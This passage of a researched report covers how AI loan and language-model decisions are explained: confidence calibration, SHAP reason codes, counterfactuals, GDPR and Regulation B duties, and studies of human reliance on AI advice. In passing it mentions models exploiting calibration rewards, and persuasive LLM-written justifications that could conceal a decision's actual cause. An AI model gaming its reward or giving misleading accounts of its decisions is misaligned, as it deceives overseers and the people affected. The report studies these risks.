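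Damani and colleagues report that their method improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, while the ordinary reward made calibration worse. The later *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses confidence stated during the reasoning, has the more modest aim of improving calibration without "substantially" reducing accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of rewards, in which the bonus for a right answer can depend on the stated confidence, and finds that models exploit some of them on practical datasets. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

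All these methods need training questions with known answers. A lender could train a model this way on founding dates, or on past loans once it knew who had repaid. It couldn't use questions such as whether a refusal was fair, because they have no agreed answer.

### Does the stated number reflect an internal estimate?

A model could write "90%" simply because people often write such numbers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for an internal estimate of confidence in Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They gave the model trivia questions with its earlier answers and asked it to rate its confidence in them.

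The important position turned out to be the line break immediately after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations there cannot depend on a later request for a rating. The researchers intervened in several ways:

- They added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the activations at the line break, and the rating rose or fell. The same change one token later had no effect.
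- They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question the model had rated differently. The rating moved towards that of the other question, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed.
- They stopped the line break from receiving information from the answer, or stopped the final position from receiving information from the line break. With a short prompt, either change altered about 20% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control.

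The model had therefore started to assess its answer before it was prompted to. The effects were partial, so other routes probably contribute to the rating. Similar experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small gave broadly similar results, but all three models are small compared with the leading commercial ones.

The stated confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe the ratings as a richer evaluation of the answer, though average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

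A language model's stated confidence seems to omit some of its internal information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma's activations just before it chose an option on multiple-choice questions. The activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a second measure, calibrated confidence. Neither measure added much to what the activations already showed, and each captured information the other lacked. The paper also finds that this internal signal drives the model's decision to abstain.

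Language models estimate their accuracy less well when asked about a whole series of answers. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people predicted they would answer 18.0 questions correctly on average, answered 15.5 correctly, and then lowered their estimate to 16.7. ChatGPT predicted 22.7, answered 16.3 correctly, and then raised its estimate to 22.9. Evidently, ChatGPT did not turn an internal signal about each answer into a sensible estimate of its total.

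The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. Gemma's expected calibration error was 0.12 when it chose from named confidence levels and 0.17 when a shorter prompt asked for a digit from 0 to 9, but Kumaran and colleagues used different questions for the second test, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Kadavath and colleagues saw a clearer effect when they replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which significantly worsened accuracy and calibration. A lender should therefore measure calibration with the exact prompt it plans to use, and repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

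As with the loan models, readers can't tell from even a well-calibrated number how the model reached its answer. The lending agent could state the same 90% confidence in a default whether it relied on the missed payment or on the remark about a divorce. Readers may not be able to tell which question the model answered, either. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out necessary context, and only 5.7% of the attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. If two companies share the employer's name, the model could give the founding date of the wrong one with 95% confidence.

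## From descriptors to reasons given to the person affected

A lender that refuses a loan usually sends the applicant a short letter with a few reasons, not a table of attributions or a decision path. In the United States, these reasons often come from a list of numbered standard phrases called reason codes. On one such list, code 32 means that card balances are too high compared with the credit limits. Reducing a model's output to two or three of these phrases takes several steps, each of which discards information.

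### From an attribution to a refusal notice

For the refused applicant and a lender that gives two reasons, the steps are:

| Step | Result | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a baseline (all applicants) | M +0.258, D +0.108, J +0.033 | How the applicant compares with any other group |
| Rank the contributions | M, D, J | How much more M contributed than D |
| Group related features | Payment history, debt, employment | Which record in each group raised the risk |
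| Keep the top two | Payment history, debt | The new job |
| Attach standard wording | "Recent missed payment", "Debt too high" | The score, the threshold and how the features interact |

A different baseline can produce different reasons. If the lender compared this applicant only with people who had also missed a payment, the top two reasons would be the debt and the new job.

Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the US rule on credit refusals, a lender that uses a scoring system can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among all applicants or among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. If most people who barely pass also have high debt, debt will rank lower in the second comparison. The invented lender's accepted applicants all have a risk of 0.20. Using them as the baseline gives SHAP values of 0.413, 0.133 and 0.053, so the order doesn't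 change.

Grouping can also change the order of the reasons. When the database holds two copies of the missed-payment record, conditional SHAP gives 0.121 to each copy and 0.121 to debt. Adding the values for the two copies gives payment history 0.242, twice as much as debt. A lender that left the copies separate could list the missed payment twice, or list debt first.

The reasons are also only as stable as the ranking behind them. Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning SHAP on the same model can change a person's top feature, and therefore the first reason on the notice. Using a different method can also change the reasons. SHAP ranks this applicant's debt above the new job, but the corrected scores that Létoffé and colleagues propose give them equal weight in the refusal.

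Suppose the applicant reads the notice, pays off the debt and applies again. The risk falls from 0.80 to 0.60, but the lender still refuses. The SHAP values are now +0.192 for the missed payment, +0.117 for the new job and −0.108 for the low debt, so the second notice lists the new job as a reason. The lender had left it out of the first notice because it ranked third. Both notices correctly report the top two contributions, but acting on the first was not enough to get the applicant the loan.

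### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. Their method searches for altered data x′ that stay close to the applicant's real data x but bring the score close to a target y′. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises changing the applicant's data. The search increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. To measure distance, they add up the changes in the features after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

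d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people's values from the feature's median. Dividing by it affects which change counts as smallest. Suppose an applicant could get a loan by cutting debt by £3,000 or by raising income by £2,000, and the median absolute deviations are £6,000 for debt and £2,000 for income. The income change is smaller in pounds, but the debt change has a distance of 0.5, compared with 1 for income, so the method selects the debt change.

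The loan model has only yes/no features, so the distance can simply be the number of answers that change:

| Change | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| M only | 0.20 | grant |
| D only | 0.60 | refuse |
| J only | 0.80 | refuse |
| D and J | 0.20 | grant |

In the nearest counterfactual, the applicant has no missed payment. If the notice had given the other counterfactual, which requires both lower debt and a longer time in the job, the applicant would have learned that paying off the debt was not enough.

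A person can't act on every counterfactual. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of telling an applicant that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger but might be able to cancel some credit cards. Explanations restricted to changes a person can make are called actionable recourse. To produce them, a developer has to specify which features are fixed, which can change in only one direction, and which combinations are possible.

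These constraints are hard to write because features can change together. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, so a developer might mark M as fixed. The software would then recommend paying off the debt and staying in the job for a year. But M covers only the last year, so by then the missed payment would no longer count. An applicant who waited, without missing another payment or changing jobs, would have a risk of 0.20 with the debt still unpaid, assuming the lender doesn't change its model.

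A refusal can have several correct counterfactual explanations. The refused applicant has two minimal ones, and larger models can have many more. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least five of ten warning signs. An applicant with seven could get the loan by removing any three, which can be done in 35 ways. The lender decides which to mention, and could choose the one that reveals least about its model or steers the applicant towards a product it sells. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which reduces the problem, but 35 would be too many for a letter.

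### European law

The broadest European right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When an organisation makes a decision solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that academics debated for six years whether the regulation created a right to an explanation.

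The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered much of that question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post about the case, notes that the customer's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

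According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. One appropriate way to do this may be to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, also requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

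An organisation can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a general rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Some national courts had previously accepted much less. Górski describes decisions by an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court that required a company to disclose only aggregate weights, covering all its decisions. Such weights can be misleading about one person. For example, income might have half the weight overall, even though credit history decided that person's case. Aggregate weights alone now seem unlikely to satisfy the CJEU, since they don't show how the company used the person's own data.

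The Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply through national law from 20 November 2026, has a more specific rule for loans. Under Article 18(8), as Górski summarises it, consumers can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The duty applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer approve each decision. The GDPR right is narrower in this respect, although a 2023 CJEU judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA extended it to an agency's score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score.

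Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had moved its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027.

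The refused loan applicant may never need Article 86, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies to credit scoring instead. It is less clear how much Article 86 adds elsewhere, a question Radtke raises in *Right to explanation* now that the CJEU has found a right to an explanation of specific decisions in the GDPR.

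### The American rule

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed internal policy. According to the official interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

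The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and could not use phrases from a sample form that didn't reflect the actual reasons. The bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons still stands because it comes from Regulation B itself. Lenders now have less official advice on how to meet that duty when they use a machine-learning model.

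### Which descriptors could meet each test

None of these laws prescribes a technical method, so matching them with descriptors is a matter of judgement:

| Law | What the person must learn | Closest descriptors | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Which of their data the organisation used, and how | A decision path or sufficient reasons, with a counterfactual | Any other steps in the procedure, such as a manual check |
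| Consumer Credit Directive | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | The same, with the score and threshold | The risks of the processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Sufficient reasons or attributions, for the main elements | The system's role |
| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | Feature attributions | Little, if the ranking is stable and the wording accurate |

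Attributions suit the American rule best because it requires a short list of factors and accepts comparisons with an average. They are less suited to the European question of how the lender used somebody's data. An applicant can't tell from the figure of +0.108 for debt that debt matters only after a missed payment.

A counterfactual alone would probably fall short in Europe too. "You would have received the loan without the missed payment" omits that the model also used debt and time in the job. A confidence score or probability estimate alone fails all four tests because it contains no reasons.

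An explanation that only approximates the model may not describe what was "actually applied". A surrogate tree can reach the same decision as the model for different reasons, and a language model's account of its own decision may leave out what influenced it. By contrast, a lender that uses one short decision tree can read the explanation directly from the program.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from data protection law, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. They concluded that each area of law requires explanations to have different properties, and that existing methods don't fully provide these properties, especially correctness. A lender therefore can't assume that one explanation will serve a borrower, a regulator and a court hearing a liability claim.

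*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) uses faithfulness, robustness and complexity to connect explanation methods with the AI Act. A legal expert grouped the Act's explanation duties, and the researchers marked each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified for each duty. They used these results to rank the methods by their potential for compliance. This seems a sensible way to choose a method, but a method's high rank doesn't establish that the explanation sent to a particular applicant is faithful.

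### Explanation or justification?

Górski argues that a technical explanation, even an accurate one, is the wrong thing to give a consumer. He calls the usual practice a "regulatory fiction" because a company can comply formally while telling people nothing they can use. Developers designed explanation methods to find faults in models, and most consumers can't interpret the results. In earlier research he cites, lawyers who saw passages with the most influential words highlighted were unsure how to interpret them, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

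He proposes a justification instead, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions and argues from them to the decision. He compares the lender with a judge. Nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired during the case, but a judge who relies on an expert must do more than report the expert's decision. On this view, a bank that buys a score from an agency should likewise have to defend the refusal itself.

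The comparison is a good reason to require lenders to give more than a list of features. A refused applicant could reasonably ask why a new job should count against them at all, and feature attributions don't explain that. But a justification can be persuasive and still be unfaithful to how the decision was made. Suppose the lending agent refused the applicant because of the remark about a divorce. A letter carefully justifying the refusal by the missed payment and the lending policy would satisfy most readers and conceal the actual cause.

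Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation software, with a layer of expert rules to reduce errors. He acknowledges that the models can invent facts. Unless each justification is checked against the model that made the decision, this approach would make it easier to produce convincing letters for bad decisions. A lender would need both the justification and evidence that the stated reasons produced the refusal.

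*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and argues that explanation rights are a reassuring but misleading response to the mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. This argument is too pessimistic about simple models. The invented lender can state that it refuses exactly those applicants who have missed a payment and have either high debt or a new job, and an applicant or a court can understand and dispute that rule. The argument is more convincing for a neural network whose decision nobody can state as a rule like this.

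### Contesting a decision

Explanations matter because people can't challenge a decision they know nothing about. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a European consumer organisation, argues that without insight into a decision, consumers can't detect errors or discrimination. It calls for EU guidelines that make explanations meaningful and actionable, and that link them to enforcement and redress. BEUC advocates for consumers, but its basic point doesn't depend on survey evidence. If the lender recorded a missed payment by mistake, the applicant could learn from even a crude notice which record to check, and correcting it would reduce the estimated risk to 0.20.

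Stewart (2026) argues that a person can have a perfect explanation and still be unable to contest the decision. The organisation chooses what to disclose in an explanation, and the person receives it. To contest a decision, the person must be able to ask questions and test the organisation's claims against evidence. An applicant who disputes the missed payment needs the record itself, including the date and the name of the creditor who reported it.

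The loan example supports both arguments. Suppose the missed payment is real, but the lender has wrongly recorded high debt and a new job. The first notice mentions the debt, so the applicant has that corrected. The risk falls to 0.60, and the lender refuses again. The applicant learns of the job error only from the second notice. If the first notice had listed all three recorded answers as well as the two main reasons, the applicant could have corrected both errors at once and got the loan.

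## How descriptors change people's judgements

Suppose the lender's model no longer decides by itself. It recommends granting or refusing each loan, and an officer who can also read the application makes the decision. Adding a descriptor to the recommendation could affect four things that are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings of how reliable the model seems |
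| Reliance | How often people follow the model's advice |
| Accuracy of the joint decision | Share of final decisions that are right |
| Ability to predict the model | How close people come when they guess the model's output for a new case |

An officer could trust the model more without following it more often, or follow it more often and make worse decisions.

### Appropriate reliance

More reliance is an improvement only when the advice is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, distinguish two ways of getting it wrong:

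| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

They measure overreliance as the percentage of wrong advice that people accept.

Suppose a model gives an officer the right advice on 80 of 100 applications, and the officer follows 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. The officer then makes 66 correct decisions (56 by following right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice), compared with 80 if they had followed all the advice. If an explanation raised both rates by 10 percentage points, the officer would make 72 correct decisions but would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

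Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that in many experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one, people trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People with AI help did not do better than the AI alone in any of the eight studies the paper compared.

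### Confidence scores and feature explanations

To avoid that problem, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, chose a task where people and the AI were closer in ability. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on census records. Participants made their own prediction for each of 40 cases, then chose between it and the AI's. Half also saw a confidence score, stated as the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar people.

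Participants who saw confidence scores chose the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those without scores chose it at about the same rate whatever the confidence. However, the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of final decisions. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Participants found the same cases difficult as the AI did, so knowing that it was unsure didn't help them much.

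In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the scores with bar charts of Shapley values. People who saw the charts relied on the AI about equally at all confidence levels, much like people who saw neither charts nor scores, and their accuracy did not improve. But only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers selected the cases so that the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. For most of the review explanations, LIME highlighted the words that influenced the AI. For the LSAT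 questions, the researchers supplied short written arguments as explanations.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. When highlights for the recommended answer were added, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, people with AI help also did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

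Average accuracy did not change, but on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could recognize the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, which may have taught them to be more careful.

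Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting the AI didn't tell them the right answer. Even so, on the LSAT questions, 63% of people who saw the explanations rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only confidence, though the two groups were similarly accurate. A lender that chose between descriptors by surveying its officers could therefore pick one they like that doesn't improve their decisions.

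### Transparent models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing people how a whole model works helps them catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which had two features for some people and eight for others. Within each group, everyone saw the inputs and the prediction, and some also saw the weights. On typical apartments, all the versions gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

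In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, showing a two-feature model with its weights had these effects compared with an eight-feature model without them:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust | Confidence in the model was 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale |
| Reliance | No significant difference in how closely people followed the predictions |
| Accuracy on typical apartments | No meaningful difference |
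| Ability to predict the model | Clearly better |

The increase in trust was small, and a second experiment with lower prices did not find a significant one, although it did find the improvement in predicting the model's output again. That improvement probably depends on the model being small, since people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the output. In a study of 1,000 people, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, likewise found that participants worked out a model's output less accurately as the number of operations increased.

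Seeing a model's weights made people worse at correcting one kind of mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the unusual layout. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

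The effect was also absent when participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model. A lender could likewise flag unusual applications and ask officers for a first judgement before showing them the model's advice. On typical apartments, though, participants would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

### Prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are helped by seeing conformal sets, which are sets of possible answers that grow when the model is less certain. The 450 participants in the main trial identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of name in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched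 the two kinds of set so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with fixed sets on all three tasks. On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with fixed sets. Conformal sets helped most when they held a single answer, because participants had nothing to choose between. In a repeat of the Reddit task with slightly larger conformal sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

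The model's first choice was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments, which made it more accurate than the participants. It was also more accurate than them on the names, but not on the photographs. The trial doesn't show whether sets of answers work better than confidence scores, because no participant saw a single answer with a score.

A prediction set can also leave out information the decision maker needs. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision maker to use such a set is not well defined. In the earlier loan example, an applicant with a 0.60 risk of default received the set "default or repayment". An officer could tell from this that the prediction was uncertain, but not that the model gave default a higher probability than repayment.

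### What readers think a language model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares readers' confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. It measures two gaps:

- The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error. Readers' confidence generally matched the models' actual accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did.
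- The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, although readers' confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models'. A lender could do the same by having its model write that a company "was probably founded in 2009" when its confidence is moderate and "was founded in 2009" only when its confidence is high.

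This remedy can convey only the information already in the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, on realistic factual questions, confidence signals typically separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In its example, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require discarding more than half of its valid answers. Even a reader who understood the model's confidence perfectly would therefore accept many errors or reject many good answers.

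### Trust among people affected by a decision

An explanation can also influence whether people challenge a decision made about them. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. The average ratings on seven-point scales were:

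| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. That is a benefit if the ruling is right, but the press release doesn't mention any test of whether participants could recognize a wrong ruling. Appeals are one of the main ways to correct wrong rulings, so if explanations discourage justified and unjustified appeals equally, more mistakes will stand. Similarly, a lender that improves the letters explaining its decisions could receive fewer complaints without making better decisions.

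People with a real case may react differently from people imagining one. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found no studies of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them.

Explanations may add little to people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI advice slightly raised participants' confidence, but there was no evidence that explanations raised it further.

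### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The same researchers later covered generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. That later analysis is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. Both use Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation:

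| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI help usually improved people's performance, but on average people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second row of the 2026 analysis is less certain because only 171 of its results included a test of the AI alone.

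In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but it doesn't report a similar link for the stricter comparison. The larger gains may therefore have come from people following a more accurate AI more often, as in the example of the 100 loan applications. The finding is also exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

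Which partner was better alone mattered much more in the 2024 analysis. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of +0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
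| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why a confidence score could improve reliance in Zhang and colleagues' experiment without improving accuracy.

### When checking an explanation is easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people overrely on AI partly because checking its advice takes effort. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an argument for an answer to a comprehension question can take as long as working out the answer. The researchers predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance if they made checking much easier than doing the task alone.

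One experiment used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. Whenever it recommended a wrong exit, the highlighted path crossed a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also improved accuracy. Later studies changed the cost of checking and the reward for a right answer:

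- Some participants received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong advice than people who saw it highlighted, and an exploratory analysis found no difference from giving no explanation.
- In a small group of 15 people, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. None of them accepted any wrong advice.
- Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

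These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Anyone can see when a path crosses a wall, which proves that the recommended route is wrong. The words highlighted in a beer review only show what influenced the model, and even a perfectly faithful account of that influence can accompany a wrong answer. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the maze results and those of Bansal and colleagues.

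People who can check an explanation may still overlook the problem, as they did with the three-bathroom apartment, or have little reason to make the effort. An officer paid per application processed may accept the model's advice because checking it brings little reward, as it did for participants offered 1 cent per maze.

An officer who sees the feature attributions for the refused applicant can easily check whether the payment was really missed. If it was, the officer would need evidence beyond the attributions, such as the repayment records of similar borrowers, to check whether 0.80 is the right risk.
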